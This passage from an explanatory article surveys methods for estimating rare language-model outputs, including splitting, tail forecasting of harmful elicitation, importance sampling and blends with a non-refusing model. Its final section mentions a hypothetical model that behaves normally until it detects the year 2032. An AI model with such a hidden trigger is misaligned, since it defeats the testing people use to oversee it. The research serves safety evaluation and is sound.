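The error was a factor of five only after Wu and Hilton had corrected the estimates with their fitted curve, which relies on the true probabilities of other tokens. A fourth method, which fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, was barely better than the constant guess. QLD did worse than the two searches even when Wu and Hilton gave it many more inputs, which suggests that the independence assumption limited its accuracy. Parulekar and Liu later fixed a bug in the public QLD code, so the method is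 somewhat better than these figures show.

### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. A probability of one in a million, for example, is six conditional steps of one in ten:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001.

Suppose a tester can score how close each case comes to the event. They draw 1,000 random cases, keep the 100 with the highest scores, and use the lowest of those 100 scores as a threshold. They copy the 100 cases until there are 1,000 again, then change each copy slightly, rejecting any change that takes it below the threshold. The best 100 of the new cases set a higher threshold, and the tester repeats the process. Each round keeps a tenth of the cases, so if the event occurs at the sixth threshold, its estimated probability is one in a million.

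This takes about 6,000 cases, not counting the small changes. If the copies move far enough to be effectively independent, the relative standard error is

√(6 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000)) ≈ 23%.

Ordinary sampling would need about 18.5 million cases for the same accuracy.

Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, makes small changes to activations rather than text, because replacing even one word can change a text greatly. Its score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. The method starts with 2,000 activations. In each round, it keeps roughly the 40% with the highest scores and makes 900 small moves. Reaching a probability of one in a million takes about 15 rounds. One estimate takes 300 to 400 times as long as with QLD.

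Random moves could easily produce activations that no input would cause. To prevent this, the method favours moves that are likely under a distribution fitted to real activations. The result is therefore the token's probability under that distribution, which may differ from its probability on real inputs.

The thickness of that distribution's tails can greatly affect the estimates. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 tokens on hexadecimal inputs with the two-layer model. With their standard heavy-tailed distribution, 8% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low, compared with 92% with a normal distribution. The choice of distribution made little difference on the two other kinds of input they tried.

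Repeating an estimate doesn't reveal such errors. When Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on the same token, the results usually agreed closely, even when all five were far from the true value. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors.

### Why the ranking reverses

Parulekar and Liu scored the methods with their own loss, which doesn't require fitting a curve. The table gives the average losses, and lower is better. The loss penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally at α = 1.5, and penalizes underestimates more at α = 2.

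| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Two layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

At α = 1.5, the average losses of ITGIS and MHIS ranged from 225 to 707. Much of that loss comes from the penalty for estimates of zero, whose size depends on the constant ε in the loss.

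GA-AMLS does better at α = 1.5 because its estimates are centred closer to the truth. The two methods nearly tie on the two-layer model because of the hexadecimal inputs. On the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS averages 19 and QLD averages 52. The advantage of GA-AMLS is also mostly on the rarest tokens. QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models for tokens more common than about 1 in 2 million.

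GA-AMLS does worse than QLD at α = 2 because its errors vary more from token to token, and some of its estimates are far too low. At α = 1.5, overestimating or underestimating by a factor of 1,000 gives a loss of about 59. At α = 2, an overestimate by that factor gives a loss of 5.9 and an underestimate gives 992. One such underestimate in every hundred tokens would add 9.9 to the average loss, which is more than QLD's total on the one-layer model. QLD tends to overestimate, so it avoids most of these large losses.

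Both methods do poorly against a constant guess, which Parulekar and Liu don't include in their comparison. At α = 1.5, guessing 1 in 10 million for every token would give a loss of at most 16.2 on any token, which is below GA-AMLS's average on all three models. At α = 2, even giving every token a probability of 1 would give a loss of no more than 20, far less than either method's average on the two larger models. The constant guess has an unfair advantage, since it relies on knowing that every target lies between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and it can't distinguish one token from another. But the comparison shows that a few enormous errors dominate these averages, and someone who needs to trust a single estimate can't tell in advance whether it will be one of them.

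### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from prompts instead of tokens. A deployed model usually chooses its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's *elicitation probability*. If a company tests 1,000 prompts and then receives 100,000 similar ones, some of the new prompts will probably be riskier than any it tested, and the method forecasts how much riskier.

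It converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It then fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of n, where a score at position n is one that 1 prompt in n exceeds. Extending the line to a larger n gives the forecast.

For example, suppose 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, every tenfold increase in n halves the exponent, so the forecast is 10⁻² (1%) for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ (10%) for the riskiest in 100,000. The behaviour would almost certainly not have appeared in the test, but it would be likely to appear if someone repeated the riskiest of the 100,000 prompts a few dozen times.

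In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used prompts that sought information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. For each subject, they measured the probability that the model would respond with one specific harmful sentence. This takes a single run of the model per prompt, because the probability of the sentence is the product of its token probabilities. They used the results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

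The straight-line forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, missed by an average of 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that percentage and the 1.7-order average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The straight-line method gave underestimates 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

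The company also needs to know the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance that at least one of many prompts produces a rare output can be high even if the probability for each prompt is small. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test prompts to forecast this chance for up to 500,000 prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

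A smaller test used whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key word. Each prompt was sampled 100 or 500 times, which can't measure probabilities much below 1%. The forecasts missed by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. 75% of the time, they also correctly predicted when the riskiest prompt would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

The accuracy of these forecasts depends on the shape of the tail. In extreme value theory, the largest of many independent draws tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is straight. They base this on an analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls along a similar line as developers use more computing power. The forecasts will be too low if the true tail is heavier, and too high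 if the scores have a ceiling.

A small test can also miss a whole type of prompt. If 1 prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that nearly always elicits the rare output, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably not include one, and the ten highest scores will then contain no information about the trick. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion would require six.

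### Estimating the chance of a whole response

Several newer methods estimate how often a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that alters the model's activations so that it behaves badly more often, then weights its responses to recover the original rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

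Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the model to produce the rare output more often. The importance weights that correct for this change multiply from token to token, so they penalized large departures from the original model and adjusted the penalty as training progressed. They tested over 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, on two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the reference value. Each estimate used only 128 samples after training.

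This is the best evidence so far that importance sampling can work for such rare outputs. However, the most accurate tests used events that depended on whether particular tokens appeared, which a program can check exactly. Training the copy also requires a signal that it is getting closer to the event, and this is much harder to write for an event like "deletes the customer's records".

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to partly written responses. Suppose a model has begun 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and 5 of them look suspicious. The method might resample these 5 into 50 copies with a weight of 0.001 each, and cut the other 95 down to 50 with a weight of 0.019 each. The total weight is still 1, but half of the computing goes to the suspicious beginnings. The final estimate is the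 combined weight of the responses that turn out harmful. This estimate is right on average even if the method is poor at identifying suspicious beginnings, though single estimates are then less reliable. Unlike GA-AMLS, the method uses only text that the model produced, so it needs no fitted distribution of activations.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a version of it that no longer refuses requests. They measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request and extend the trend to the original model. With Qwen 3 4B, the method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. But their test measured discrimination, meaning how well the estimates separated prompts that produced a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those that never did. An estimator could pass this test even if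 every estimated rate were ten times too low.

### From test tokens to catastrophes

The most thorough tests used a single output token, tiny models and inputs drawn from a known formula. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer who feared a particular token could block it. A catastrophe is more likely to involve a long series of actions, such as planning an attack and carrying it out.

Estimates also depend on how outputs are classified as catastrophic. For long outputs, researchers usually use another language model as the judge, as Pernice and Aranguri did to identify harmful answers. If such a judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses will look about a hundred times as common as it is, even if the method estimates the rate of flagged responses perfectly.

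Estimates are harder to check for larger models. Yang and colleagues used only small models because measuring accuracy across hundreds of events takes so much sampling. Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs per distribution each produced one token, whereas an agent may write many thousands of tokens in one task. Without a measured rate for comparison, a developer can't tell whether an estimate of 1 in a billion is right or a thousand times too low.

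The input distribution may be the hardest part to reproduce. Nobody can write a formula for what users will type next year, and attackers will change their prompts as they learn what works. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failure rate on this year's inputs might be close to zero. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution that gives every possible input some chance of appearing. That could show whether the model would ever fail in this way, but it would no longer estimate how often the model fails in use.
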